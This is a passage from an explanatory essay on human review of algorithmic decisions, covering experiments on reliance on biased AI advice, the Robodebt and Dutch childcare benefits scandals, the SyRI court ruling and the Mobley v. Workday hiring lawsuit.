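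In a similar test of hiring in 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates, with recommendations from simulated AI that imitated the racial bias of language models. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, the participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, the participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. In a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

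Training may not solve the problem. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI critically. One group received sound advice and scored 85% for diagnostic accuracy. The other group, whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases, scored 73%. Better software can also make reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found in 2022 that recruiters with a more accurate AI system put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with a weaker one.

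Reviewers also override good recommendations. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied job tests at 15 companies and found that workers left sooner when they were hired by managers who ignored the results more often. In a study of bail decisions in a large American city, Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some people can override an algorithm well, but an employer would need to find out which of its recruiters can.

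The legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. When the system goes wrong, its operators can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake. A recruiter who approves 1,960 rejections in an afternoon would be in this position. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works before they may use the algorithm. The experiments support him on routine checking, although most used artificial tasks and none tested a formal objection.

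Review can work when the reviewer has information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline used an algorithm that scored the risk to each child. They had also heard from the caller and could look up the family's records. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. Another approach is to make reviewers form their own view before seeing the recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar methods reduced excessive reliance on AI, though participants disliked them.

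An objection can also supply this knowledge, which may be partly why the Medicare appeals were much more successful than routine checking in the experiments. An employer would therefore do better to give a few reviewers time to consider objections properly than to have every recruiter approve long lists.

### Robodebt

In Australia, hundreds of thousands of people received wrongful debt notices even though they could object. The government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Its software, which did not use machine learning, divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

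Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the software would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout the year. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. If she could not, the government could demand the money back.

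The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Many paid because they assumed the calculation was right or no longer had the records to challenge it. Some appealed to a tribunal and won. From March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaged income could not establish a debt. The department neither appealed against his rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not easily learn of these rulings and use them.

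Court cases eventually ended the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government recalculated her debt and dropped it, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato also sued, and in November that year the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaged income alone. By then, lawyers had started a class action. In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money it had collected, about A$751 million from 381,000 people, and to cancel the remaining debts. It agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle the class action, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million after new evidence emerged about what officials had known.

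### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over roughly the same period, and for some years before it, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It could reclaim a whole year's childcare benefit, often more than €10,000, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes.

Software played a larger part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than machine learning did in Robodebt, but it was not the only cause. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk and treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), were not told why the model had picked them. Officials decided to reclaim the full amount because they read the law strictly.

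Parents objected, but the tax authority left many objections unanswered for months or years and withheld documents that could have helped them. Those who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families, but this had little effect.

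The scandal finally came to light because the lawyer Eva González Pérez, the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists kept pursuing it. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. It promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 victims, but many were still waiting for compensation for their full losses.

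In both countries, each objection concerned one person's debt, so officials could correct that debt, or ignore or fight the objection, without reconsidering the method that produced all the other debts. If the Australian department had been required to review every similar debt after losing an appeal, Carney's first ruling could have ended the scheme more than two years earlier.

### Challenging the whole system

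In the Netherlands, a coalition of civil rights groups and a trade union challenged an entire system, SyRI, in court. SyRI combined data from many government databases to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud, and municipalities had used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose how the system calculated risk, so neither the people it flagged nor the court could check the calculations.

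The coalition did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been hard because people did not know it had flagged them. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using the system. But the ruling did not compensate anyone, and parliament later passed a broader data-sharing law, which critics call "Super SyRI".

### Mobley v. Workday

The largest American case about AI in hiring has moved more slowly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies discrimination and says its technology considers only qualifications.

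So far, Judge Rita Lin has mostly decided which claims may proceed. In 2024 she accepted that a software supplier could in principle be liable as an agent of the employers that use its product. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants may bring age claims based on disparate impact, according to HR Dive, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. In June she allowed claims under California law, along with a claim that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

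Lin also allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join an age claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. Her decision was provisional, and Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" to obtain it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reverse the decision. The company also opposed the applicants' request to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of people. The hearing on both questions is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

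Lawyers in a joint lawsuit can in theory demand the records of thousands of applicants and compare them, but they have struggled to get them. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday also could not be made to produce its customers' applicant data, which belongs to those customers under their contracts. The ruling on bias tests is troubling because it gives companies a way to test for bias without revealing the results to the people affected.

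Workday now cites gaps in the evidence in its defence. It argues that nothing shows its AI features scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants had obtained did not include it. Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs fail anyway, and the software could still have changed who was rejected.

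Lin has not yet decided whether Workday acted as the employers' agent in practice, or whether its software discriminated against anyone. Even a ruling for the applicants might not establish which of them should have been interviewed, and the jobs Mobley applied for went to other people years ago.
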